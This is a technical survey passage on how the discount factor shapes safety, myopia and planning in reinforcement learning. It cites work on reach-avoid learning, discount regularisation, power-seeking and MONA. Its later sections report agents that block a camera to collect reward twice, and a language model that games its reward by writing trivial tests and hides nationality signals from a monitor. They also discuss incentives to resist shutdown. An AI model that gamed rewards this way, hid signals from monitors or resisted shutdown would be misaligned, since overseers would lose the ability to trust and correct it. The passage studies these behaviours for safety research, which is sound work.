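Control engineers often ask whether the agent can stay out of error states forever. They define a margin g(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in error states, and judge a path by its smallest margin. The best achievable value satisfies:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the agent's actions, and V(s) is positive exactly when the agent can always keep a positive margin. The equation is hard to learn from because it can have many solutions. For a single safe state with g = 1 that leads back to itself, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, and every number up to 1 satisfies it. An estimate that starts at −5 stays there even though the state is safe.

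Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

In the one-state example, the only solution is now V = 1. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so Q-learning can use the equation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for the discount in a version where an adversary disturbs the system. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues and notes that the solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

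For γ below 1, this equation can also hide late harm. Suppose every path from a state leads to a crash after D steps, with a margin of 1 before the crash and −1 from then on. Working backwards, each step shrinks the difference between V and 1 by a factor of γ, so at the start:

V = 1 − 2γᴰ

This is positive when γᴰ is below one half, so the equation labels the agent safe even when a crash is unavoidable, provided the crash is further away than the half-life of the discount. That half-life is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. If the margin is instead the number of steps left before the crash, then at γ = 0.9 the equation labels the agent safe just four steps before the crash.

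Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to tasks where the agent must reach a target without entering an error state first. They use a second margin l(s), which is negative inside the target, and reverse the sign of g, so that g is positive in error states:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min V(s′) } }

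The task is possible when the undiscounted value is zero or less. Suppose a target is D safe steps away, with l = 1 outside it and −1 inside, and g = −1 everywhere. The discounted value is again 1 − 2γᴰ, but a positive value now means failure. With discounting, only targets up to six steps away count as reachable at γ = 0.9, and only those up to 68 steps away at γ = 0.99.

The errors go in opposite directions because, when an episode stops early, an agent that has not crashed counts as safe, whereas one that has not reached its target counts as having failed. Hsu and colleagues prove that their discounted equation never labels an impossible task as possible and that, under mild conditions, it identifies almost all possible tasks as γ approaches 1. They point out that the earlier safety equation lacks this guarantee. They also prove that tabular Q-learning converges with their equation under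 conditions like the usual ones.

Designers raise γ towards 1 because a low γ can hide a crash with the equation for safety alone, and makes the agent too cautious with the reach-avoid equation. But the guaranteed speed of convergence falls as γ rises, and the guarantee disappears at γ = 1. A learner can save time by starting with a lower γ and raising it in stages, using the table from each stage as the starting point for the next.

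*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted equations change what counts as reachable, and proposes one that keeps the boundary between success and failure in the same place. In its numerical experiments, that boundary matched the one from standard control methods.

### Safe arrival without randomness

Discounting doesn't always distort the boundary. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy with a reward of 1 for reaching a known safe region and 0 for everything else, ending the episode when the agent arrives or fails. If nothing is random, a policy that arrives safely after N steps has a value of βᴺ, where β is the discount factor, and a policy that never arrives safely has a value of 0. Since βᴺ is small for a distant success but still positive, any β between 0 and 1 separates success from failure correctly.

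This also works well with a table. If all entries start at zero and updates use only real transitions, an entry can become positive only if a safe path to the region exists. But the values can become too small for an approximate method to distinguish from zero. At β = 0.9, safe arrival after 500 steps is worth about 10⁻²³.

When outcomes are random, the discount factor β can determine whether an agent chooses a safe route or a dangerous one. Suppose one route takes ten steps and always succeeds, while another takes one step and fails half the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. At β = 0.9, the long route is worth 0.35 and the short one 0.45, so the agent chooses the dangerous route. At β = 0.99, the values are 0.90 and 0.495, so it chooses the safe one.

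Yun and colleagues know the system's dynamics and supplement the learned values with a safety filter. The filter adjusts each action so that the backup policy can still return the vehicle to the safe region within a fixed time. Agents with this filter stayed safe in every test episode on both the lane-keeping and quadrotor tasks. When the filter was removed after training, no quadrotor episode was safe.

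### Estimating risk a few steps ahead

An agent can also estimate undiscounted risk over a fixed number of steps. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) combines tabular Q-learning with a second learner that counts transitions. The second learner uses these counts to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, assuming the agent takes the safest-looking action at every step after the first. It adds a margin for uncertainty and blocks actions whose risk is above a limit. If no action is below the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

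Mitta and colleagues compared m = 2 with m = 3 in a small Pacman game, where the agent had to eat two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. The risk limit was 0.33 and γ was 0.9. Each run stopped once more than 75% of all episodes so far had succeeded, or after 1,500 episodes.

| Method | Episodes | Wins | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimated 2 steps ahead | 311 | 234 | 77 |
| Risk estimated 3 steps ahead | 275 | 207 | 68 |
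| Q-learning without risk estimates | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

The risk-aware agent with the longer look-ahead (m = 3) reached the target success rate 36 episodes sooner than the one with m = 2, and with nine fewer failures. Both agents failed in about 25% of episodes, but the stopping rule made that rate almost inevitable, so the episode and failure counts are a more useful comparison. Each result comes from a single agent, so the difference may be due to chance. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the m = 3 agent may have moved away from danger before it was trapped. They also point out that looking further ahead raises all the risk estimates, so a stricter limit with m = 2 might have had the same effect.

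Their other experiment, on a slippery bridge, used m = 2 throughout and averaged the results of ten agents. Agents with five actions and no prior knowledge of the transitions failed 54 times in 500 episodes under a limit of 0.33, while Q-learning failed 990 times in 1,500. Uninformed agents failed more often under a much stricter limit of 0.01, 418 times in 1,500 episodes. An agent near danger judged every action too risky, picked one at random, and kept repeating it if it seemed harmless. With accurate prior knowledge and an even stricter limit of 0.0033, agents failed only about once in 500 episodes.

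Looking a few steps ahead helps when danger is close, as on the bridge and near the ghost. It can't detect the cost 50 steps away, because everything beyond m steps has a weight of zero. It can also miss risks that build up, because the estimate assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. In the shutdown example, running fast for one step and then acting safely has a risk of 0.01, far below a limit of 0.33. The agent could therefore run fast at every step, although doing so would almost certainly cause a shutdown within 1,000 steps.

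## When a shorter horizon works better or is safer

A low discount factor makes an agent give little weight to distant reward and late harm. It also reduces the effect of some errors in the agent's estimates of the future, and it weakens any reason to give up reward now for influence later. Either of these last two effects can make a shorter horizon the better choice.

### When estimates of the future are mostly noise

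Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. *Quick* gives a reward of 1 and *slow* gives 0.5. Each then leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to a bad state, which gives none. The designer cares about the return at γ = 0.99, where reaching the good state adds 99. The agent has tried each action five times and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

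At γ = 0 the agent always picks *quick*. At γ = 0.99, one extra success for *slow* in five tries raises the estimated value of *slow* by 0.2 × 99 = 19.8, far more than the 0.5 difference in immediate reward. The agent therefore picks *slow* whenever that action happened to succeed more often. The table gives the average loss, measured at γ = 0.99, from planning with each discount factor.

| True chance of the good state, *quick* / *slow* | Loss when planning with γ = 0 | Loss when planning with γ = 0.99 |
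|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 60% / 40% | 0 | 3.4 |
| 10% / 90% | 78.7 | 0.13 |

When both actions lead to the same future, the far-sighted agent chooses wrongly 38% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.5. A short horizon helps more in the middle row, where the action with the higher immediate reward also has the better future, so noise can only cause mistakes. In the last row, the action with the higher immediate reward has the worse future, and the short horizon loses far more than it could save in either of the other rows.

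Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade-off for MDPs in general in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities from data and solves the estimated MDP exactly with a discount factor γ. The designer judges the resulting policy in the true MDP with a higher discount factor, γ_target. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all states, between the best possible value and the policy's value. The analysis also applies to a Q-learning agent that replays a fixed data set covering every state-action pair until its table converges, because the table then solves the same estimated MDP.

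If rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is at most the sum of a bias term and an estimation term:

bias = (γ_target − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ_target)(1 − γ))

estimation error = (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of samples of each state-action pair, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some transition probabilities, with the rewards fixed. Jiang and colleagues prove that |Π| never falls as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, |Π| is typically 1 at γ = 0 and reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies for some γ below 1. Lowering γ therefore works like choosing a simpler statistical model, which has fewer ways to fit the noise.

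### What the bias bound guarantees

To derive the bias term, take any fixed policy and compare its returns under the two discount factors. A reward t steps away has weight γ_targetᵗ in one return and γᵗ in the other. Since no reward exceeds R_max, the difference between the returns is at most:

R_max × sum of (γ_targetᵗ − γᵗ) = R_max × [ 1/(1 − γ_target) − 1/(1 − γ) ]

Putting the bracket over a common denominator gives the bias term, B. Let π be the best policy for γ_target and π′ the best policy for γ. Lowering the discount factor from γ_target to γ reduces the value of π by at most B. At γ, π′ is at least as good as π. Raising the discount factor back to γ_target cannot reduce the value of π′, because no reward is negative. So at γ_target, the value of π′ is at most B below the value of π.

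For γ_target = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 100 − 10 = 90. No policy can be worth more than 100, so a guarantee of losing at most 90 is weak by itself. In the 20-step walk, planning with γ = 0.9 loses nothing, because the agent walks. At γ = 0.89 the agent stays and loses 71.8, while the bound rises only to 90.9. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this bound is usually very loose in practice.

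A tighter bound has to use more information about the MDP. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss when the model is accurate. One is how much the optimal values, computed at the lower γ, differ between states. If they differ by at most 1, the bound for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 drops from 90 to 9. Another is how much the action changes the next-state probabilities. If actions never change these probabilities, the bias is zero and even γ = 0 gives an optimal policy.

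The estimation term is also too pessimistic to use for choosing γ. For ten states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies, the sum of the two terms is smallest when the effective horizon is about √n/10.4, where n is the number of samples of each state-action pair. An effective horizon of 10 steps therefore minimizes the bound when n is about 10,900, and even then the bound only guarantees a loss of at most 95 out of 100. For a horizon of 100 steps, n must be about 1.1 million. The bound does correctly imply that the best γ should rise with the amount of data.

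### How the best discount factor rises with data

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five next states, with random probabilities, and the mean rewards lay between 0 and 1. The agent saw 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random steps each and planned with a range of discount factors. They scored the resulting policies at γ = 0.99.

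The average best γ rose with the number of runs but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which is an effective horizon of less than three steps. The pattern held in almost every individual MDP. *POMRL* (2022) also found that more data raises the best γ, as does giving more weight to a correct prior estimate of the transitions.

However, these MDPs suit a short horizon. The agent can usually reach any state within a step or two, so no large reward is many unrewarded steps away. Even 50 runs give only about 25 samples per state-action pair. The experiment shows that a low γ can help when data are scarce, but an effective horizon of three steps would be disastrous in the 20-step walk.

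Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose γ without knowing the true MDP. They split the transitions into three parts, planned on two of them, and scored the policy at γ = 0.99 in a model built from the third, rotating the parts. Over 10,000 random MDPs, this came close to the best of three fixed discount factors (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every data size, and no fixed value was best at all sizes. They warn that a model built from a small validation set can itself favour a myopic policy.

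### A lower discount factor as a hidden assumption

Statisticians call any deliberate restriction that reduces overfitting regularisation. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, show what a lower γ assumes when it plays this role. They compare it with an agent that keeps γ_target but mixes its estimated transition probabilities with a fixed distribution over next states, the same for every state and action. If the fixed distribution gets weight w, the agent's Q-values satisfy:

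Q(s, a) = r + γ_target (1 − w) × (expected next value by the estimate) + γ_target w × (expected next value by the fixed distribution)

The last term is the same number for every state and action. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in an MDP that never ends, so we can drop this term. This leaves the ordinary equation with discount factor γ = γ_target(1 − w).

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives w = 1/11, so the agent plans as if, on average, one step in 11 took it to a state unrelated to its action.

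This weight is the same for every pair, however much data the agent has about it. A normal statistical prior instead amounts to adding a fixed number of imaginary observations, so real data gradually outweigh it. To keep the weight at 1/11, the number of imaginary observations has to be a tenth of the number of real ones. A pair with five real observations gets half an imaginary one, and a pair with 1,000 gets 100. The implied prior is therefore strongest for the pairs with the most data, where the agent needs a prior least.

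Rathnam and colleagues propose a separate weight for each pair instead. Mixing reduces the variance of the estimated probabilities but adds bias whenever the fixed distribution is wrong. With a uniform distribution over N states, the weight that minimises the mean squared error is:

w = K/(K + n), where K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (T − 1/N)²

T is the true probability of each next state, and both sums run over all next states. For swimming right from the middle of RiverSwim, with the probabilities used earlier, K is about 1.6, so the weight is 0.24 after five observations and 0.003 after 500. Swimming left always has the same result, so K and the weight are zero.

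The agent has to estimate T. A state-action pair observed only once looks deterministic, so a direct estimate would give it no regularisation. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this in its experiments by drawing many plausible values of T and minimising the average error over them.

Across 5,000 data sets per environment, a uniform prior of equal strength on every state-action pair gave clearly smaller losses than a lower γ in RiverSwim and in random ten-state MDPs, and similar losses in a small grid world. The separate weights roughly matched or beat the best single setting without tuning. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the two methods with a single setting performed similarly, and the separate weights came close to the best result of either. In RiverSwim, the prior with the lowest loss used knowledge of the task, assuming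 that one action moves left and the other right.

The evidence on model-free learners is mixed. The 2023 paper describes a version of Q-learning that sometimes replaces the observed next state with a random one, and reports higher rewards than standard Q-learning in many environments. The 2024 paper sets a separate weight for each Q-value, which did worse than one global setting. Rathnam and colleagues explain that minimising the error in each Q-value separately pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, whereas the choice of action depends on how the values compare.

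### Hidden states and fixed data sets

An agent with incomplete observations may also gain little from looking far ahead. *On shallow planning under partial observability* starts from 10,000 random ten-state MDPs and merges states so that the agent can distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. The Blackwell threshold of the merged problem tends to fall as the agent distinguishes fewer states. When all states look alike, γ = 0 is enough, because no action changes what the agent observes next.

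A lower threshold means that, with those observations, the agent can't make better choices by using a longer horizon. The distant future may still matter to the designer. Better sensors or a memory of past observations might recover more reward than any choice of γ.

In the same paper, neural-network agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor tested, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every discount factor tested.

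An agent that learns from a fixed data set cannot check whether an action looks good only by accident. Hu and colleagues show that lowering the discount factor γ then acts as a form of pessimism. The resulting policy is the one that does best if, with a small probability at each step, the worst possible event happens instead of the one the model predicts.

They trained simulated walking robots on 50 recordings of moderately good behaviour, either alone or with 100 fragments of random behaviour added. The table shows their results for TD3+BC, a neural-network method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Each score is the average of three runs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

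| Robot | Clean data, γ = 0.99 | Clean data, γ = 0.95 | Noisy data, γ = 0.99 | Noisy data, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 62.0 | 52.2 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower γ prevented a collapse on two of the robots when the data were noisy, but lowered the walker's score by about ten points when the data were clean. It made almost no difference on the third robot. Hu and colleagues also tested a tabular method on a random MDP with 900 states, where the best γ fell as the agent's estimate of which actions the data covered became less accurate.

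### An agent with no reason to invest

The safety argument for a short horizon doesn't depend on noisy estimates. It applies even to an agent that knows its MDP exactly.

At γ = 0, the target in both Q-learning and SARSA is just the reward. An agent with such a table has no reason to accept a lower reward now in order to reach a state where it has more control later. More generally, an agent gains by giving up c units of reward now for an extra g units at every later step if:

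c < gγ/(1 − γ) = g(N − 1), where N is the effective horizon

With g = 1, the largest sacrifice worth making is 0 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The incentive disappears only at γ = 0, which is why proposals for myopic agents usually describe agents that maximise only immediate reward.

An agent with a long horizon may invest in resisting shutdown or gaining resources, because both help with many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards states that keep more options open. One of its main results concerns the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

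A small example shows how the tendency depends on γ. An agent can enter a dead end and stay there forever, or enter a hall and move on to any one of k rooms, where it then stays. Each of these places pays a reward per step, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After we multiply both returns by (1 − γ), the dead end is worth its own reward, and the hall is worth (1 − γ) times its own reward plus γ times the best room's. The average reward of the hall is 1/2, and the best of k rooms averages k/(k + 1). The share of reward functions for which entering the hall is optimal is therefore:

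(1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1)

| γ | Hall optimal, 3 rooms | Hall optimal, 9 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 90% |

If the dead end stands for being switched off, a far-sighted agent with nine alternatives would avoid it for 90% of reward functions. A myopic agent has no such tendency, but it still avoids the dead end for half of them, because entering the hall gives more immediate reward. So γ = 0 removes the incentive to keep options open without making the agent accept shutdown. These percentages describe exact optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards, not the probability that a particular trained agent would resist being switched off.

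### Learners that do not stay myopic

Setting γ to 0 may not make a learner behave myopically. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, were concerned with systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy by changing what their users like. They designed a test in which an agent repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

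| | Agent defected last time | Agent cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if γ is above 0.5. A myopic agent should therefore always defect, but Q-learning with γ = 0 and ε = 0.1 kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

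The agent could not observe its previous action, so its table had just one entry for each action. While the entry for cooperating was higher, the agent cooperated 95% of the time. Most of those moves followed another cooperation, and their average reward was 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05. While the entry for defecting was higher, most defections followed another defection, and their average reward was −0.45. Occasional defections by a cooperating agent earned 0.5 and slowly raised the entry for defecting until the agent switched. It then defected repeatedly, the rewards dropped to −0.5, and the entry for defecting fell back below the one for cooperating. The table therefore ended up comparing the rewards for repeating each action, rather than for taking it once.

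This failure occurs because the table doesn't record the agent's previous action. If it had a separate entry for each previous action, the Q-value of defecting would converge to 0.5 more than that of cooperating in both states, and the agent would defect. Setting γ = 0 therefore reliably makes an agent myopic when its table distinguishes every relevant state and has enough data, but not when the table merges relevant states.

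Selecting among agents can also bring back long-term incentives. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of myopic agents with a different learning method that normally passed the test, then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher and got copied, so cooperation often spread. A designer who trains many myopic agents and keeps the one with the highest long-run reward does the same kind of selection by hand.

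To counter this, the researchers rotated the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each cooperative move went to another agent. In most settings, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without selection, but it still reached 20% with ten agents and very frequent selection. The rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

### Foresight from an overseer

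Even an agent that stays myopic has an obvious drawback, because it can't learn a task that requires giving up anything now. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to supply the missing foresight from outside. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

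immediate reward + approval

A far-sighted overseer can lead the agent down a long corridor, although the agent maximises only the next step's total. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions the designer didn't want.

The Camera Dropbox experiment uses a grid and tabular value iteration. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent can get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Without discounting, this is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

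Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from the values of a policy that pushes in just one box. An agent that optimised one step at a time did the task as intended. As they lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent began to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large noise, some horizons allowed the agent to do the task without blocking the camera.

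Two further experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

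In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision based on the summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor did not detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the performance of the ordinarily trained model fell sharply, while that of the model trained with MONA did not.

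In MONA, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the hidden signals returned. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that only recognises the expected test cases. An agent trained with MONA can't easily discover good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

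### Which error matters more

A short horizon makes an agent less likely to cause harm that takes planning, but more likely to cause harm that it can avoid only by foreseeing it. The camera and the fast-running machine of the previous section therefore need opposite settings. Blocking the camera takes a plan, so an agent that doesn't look ahead has no reason to do it. Running the machine fast takes no plan, and at γ = 0 the agent does it for any positive bonus, however high the hazard.

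MONA could in principle handle the machine too, but the overseer would have to supply the missing knowledge. At γ = 0.99, running safely is worth 100, so a single fast step with a 1% hazard loses about 0.99 in expected future reward and gains 0.1. If the overseer subtracts 0.99 from the approval for running fast, even a myopic agent runs safely. If the overseer mistakenly believes the hazard is 0.05%, they subtract only about 0.05, and the agent runs fast. The method replaces the risk that the agent exploits a bad reward with the risk that the overseer misjudges a danger.

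Another option is to keep a short horizon for reward and learn the risk of error states separately, without discounting, as Geibel and Wysotzki do. This lets the agent account for late accidents without giving it a reason to plan for distant reward. The agent still has a reason to plan ahead to avoid error states, so the designer has to be sure the list of error states is right.

The statistical argument for a shorter horizon is that a lower γ reduces the effect of noisy transitions and of Q-learning's overestimation. Lowering γ does little harm to the policy if actions have only brief effects, or if the action with the higher immediate reward usually also leads to the better future. It does a lot of harm when a choice is irreversible or a large reward comes only after many steps without reward. The argument is weaker with more data and mostly disappears when a simulator can supply unlimited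 samples.

The safety argument for a short horizon still holds when the agent has more data. In Camera Dropbox, the agent plans with an exact model, so the statistical argument offers no reason for a short horizon, and better estimates would only help a far-sighted agent find the hack. The safety argument does not apply to the warehouse cart, because its reward for delivering parcels is correct, its corridor contains no error states, and the cart would gain nothing from extra control over the warehouse. Only a shortage of data could justify a short horizon there, and a few more trips down the corridor would supply the missing data.

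## Methods that lengthen the horizon

When short-horizon bias is a problem, the right remedy depends on its cause. Average-reward learning removes the discount factor. Reward centering and multi-step returns help when value estimates are slow to converge. Other methods raise γ during training or learn several horizons at once. Most of these methods do not address poor exploration.

### Learning without a discount factor

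Schwartz proposed R-learning in 1993. Alongside its table, the agent keeps an estimate R̄ of the reward it earns per step, and subtracts this from every reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

In R-learning, each table entry estimates how much more reward the agent collects after an action than it would at its average rate. The method updates R̄, its estimate of that average rate, only after the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. Schwartz gave no proof that R-learning converges.

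Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, supplied a version with a proof, called differential Q-learning. It changes the table and R̄ after every step, using the same gap for both:

gap = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × gap

R̄ ← R̄ + κα × gap

Here κ is a positive constant. Each update changes R̄ by κ times the change in the table, so R̄ always equals κ times the sum of all entries, plus a constant. The proof uses this to merge the two updates into one that closely resembles the update in an older method, RVI Q-learning, and then extends that method's convergence theorem.

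Suppose the agent in the 20-step walk can also walk back. The best average reward is then 1 per step. Relative to that average, a step with no reward counts as −1, so the first cell's value is 20 lower than the distant cell's. Staying in the first cell for one more step adds 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so walking beats staying by 0.9, compared with 0.022 at γ = 0.9. The agent walks regardless of the distance, which is the wrong choice if the deployment lasts only 22 steps.

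Learning can also be much faster than with a high γ. In the loop that pays 1 per step, the gap is 1 − R̄. With α = 0.1 and κ = 1, R̄ comes within 1% of the correct value after 44 updates, about the same number as with relative Q-learning.

Wan and colleagues prove that R̄ converges to the best possible average reward, and that the greedy policy earns it, if:

- the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy;
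- the correct table is unique up to an added constant;
- each pair has its own learning rate, which falls at a suitable speed;
- the agent updates every pair infinitely often;
- it updates no pair infinitely more often than another.

The first condition rules out problems with permanent accidents, such as the machine that can run fast and risk a permanent shutdown. Its long-run average reward is 0 if it always runs fast and 1 if it runs safely, so by this criterion any risk of shutdown is too high. But an agent learning on the real machine would have to cause a shutdown to find this out, and could not continue afterwards.

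Without γ, value iteration is no longer guaranteed to shrink the error with each sweep. Suppose two states alternate, one giving a reward of 2 and the other 0. With the average reward of 1 subtracted, full sweeps from a table of zeros produce the values 1 and −1, then 0 and 0, and repeat this cycle forever. Partial updates with α = 0.5 reach the correct difference of 1 after one sweep and stay there. The method can therefore still converge, but it is harder to say how long that takes.

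Differential Q-learning was tested on a queue for ten servers. Customers pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting everybody is short-sighted, because a customer who pays 1 can occupy a server that a customer paying 8 will soon need. Agents quickly learned to accept everybody, which earns about 2.2 per step. Over 80,000 steps, they typically improved to about 2.6, close to the optimum of 2.7, although they still explored at ε = 0.1. RVI Q-learning did equally well only if the designer chose a frequently visited state-action pair as its reference point, a choice that Differential Q-learning doesn't require.

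### A disaster that leaves the average unchanged

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that rewards in transient states, which the agent eventually leaves for good, do not affect the average. Suppose two routes lead to the same loop, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and one route includes an accident with a reward of −100. The policies that take these routes both have an average reward of 1, so both are average-reward optimal.

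Differential Q-learning avoids the accident here, although its average-reward criterion doesn't require it to. The accident lowers the table entry for that route by 100, so the agent takes the other route. Bias optimality, a stricter criterion, also rules out the accident, because it breaks ties in average reward by comparing the reward earned along the way.

Neither protection works if the accident brings a lasting gain, however small. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 0.999 per step and can switch to a mode that gives 1 per step, but the switch causes an accident with a reward of −100. It can switch back without penalty. The average-reward optimal policy is to switch, although its total reward exceeds that of not switching only after 101,000 steps. If the accident's reward were −1,000,000, the optimal policy would be the same, but making up the loss would take about a billion steps.

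A discounted agent declines the switch unless its effective horizon exceeds about 100,000 steps. Discounting is therefore the safer choice when the risk is a single early disaster, but the more dangerous one when the harm comes late.

### Reward centering

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep the discount factor but subtract the average reward. Their starting point is a standard decomposition of a policy's discounted value:

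V(s) = (average reward)/(1 − γ) + (relative value of s) + (remainder)

The remainder approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, but it grows with the effective horizon. In a loop of three states where one transition gives a reward of 3, the values at γ = 0.99 are about 101, 99 and 100. An ordinary agent has to learn the shared 100 separately for each table entry before the small differences between entries become reliable.

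Centered Q-learning uses the two updates of differential Q-learning, with γ restored in the gap:

gap = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The method belongs to the same family as Devraj and Meyn's relative Q-learning and takes its convergence proof from that work. If the agent's behaviour policy is fixed and keeps reaching every state, and the learning rates decrease suitably, the table converges to the optimal table minus a constant. The resulting policy is therefore optimal for the chosen γ, but centering does not itself lengthen the horizon. In the 20-step walk at γ = 0.85, a centered agent still learns to stay. Centering helps indirectly by removing the training delay that a high γ causes, which might otherwise have led a designer to lower γ.

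On the queue, Naik and colleagues measured the size of the learned values in states the agent had recently visited:

| γ | Ordinary Q-learning | Centered Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.5 | 0.51 |

A good policy earns about 2.6 per step, so the true values at γ = 0.999 are near 2,600. The values in the ordinary Q-learning table had reached little more than half of that. Ordinary Q-learning also performed worse at high discount factors, while the centered agent kept improving up to γ = 1. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned but made almost no difference to the centered version.

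A running average of observed rewards is a simpler way to estimate R̄, but it reflects the policy the agent follows while learning, which may not be the policy under evaluation. In a test with seven states in a row, the policy under evaluation earned 0.25 per step, but the running average settled near 0.5 when the agent gathered data by moving right 70% of the time. An error of 0.25 in R̄ shifts every value by 25 at γ = 0.99. Updating R̄ with the gap, as above, largely avoids this problem.

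Centering does not work for tasks that end. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 turns all rewards into zero, and wandering forever becomes as good as finishing. The cliff-walking and warehouse cart tasks are both of this kind.

### Raising the discount factor during training

An agent can start with a short horizon, which needs little data, and lengthen it as data accumulate. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, combine this with optimistic Q-learning. For a fixed effective horizon N, every entry starts at N and the t-th visit to a pair changes it by:

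Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) + β/√t ]

with γ = 1 − 1/N and α = (1 + 2N)/(t + 2N)

The agent then caps the entry at N. The bonus β/√t plays the same role as in the earlier optimistic method, and β grows as N^1.5, apart from a logarithm. The full agent lets N grow in proportion to the fifth root of the number of steps so far. It addresses all three causes of short-horizon bias: its discount factor rises, its rescaled learning rate avoids exponential delay, and its bonus directs exploration.

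The guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost over T steps compared with earning the best average throughout. If the table distinguishes everything that matters, regret is at most on the order of:

(√(|S||A|) + t_avg) T^(4/5) + |S||A| T^(1/5) + t_avg⁵

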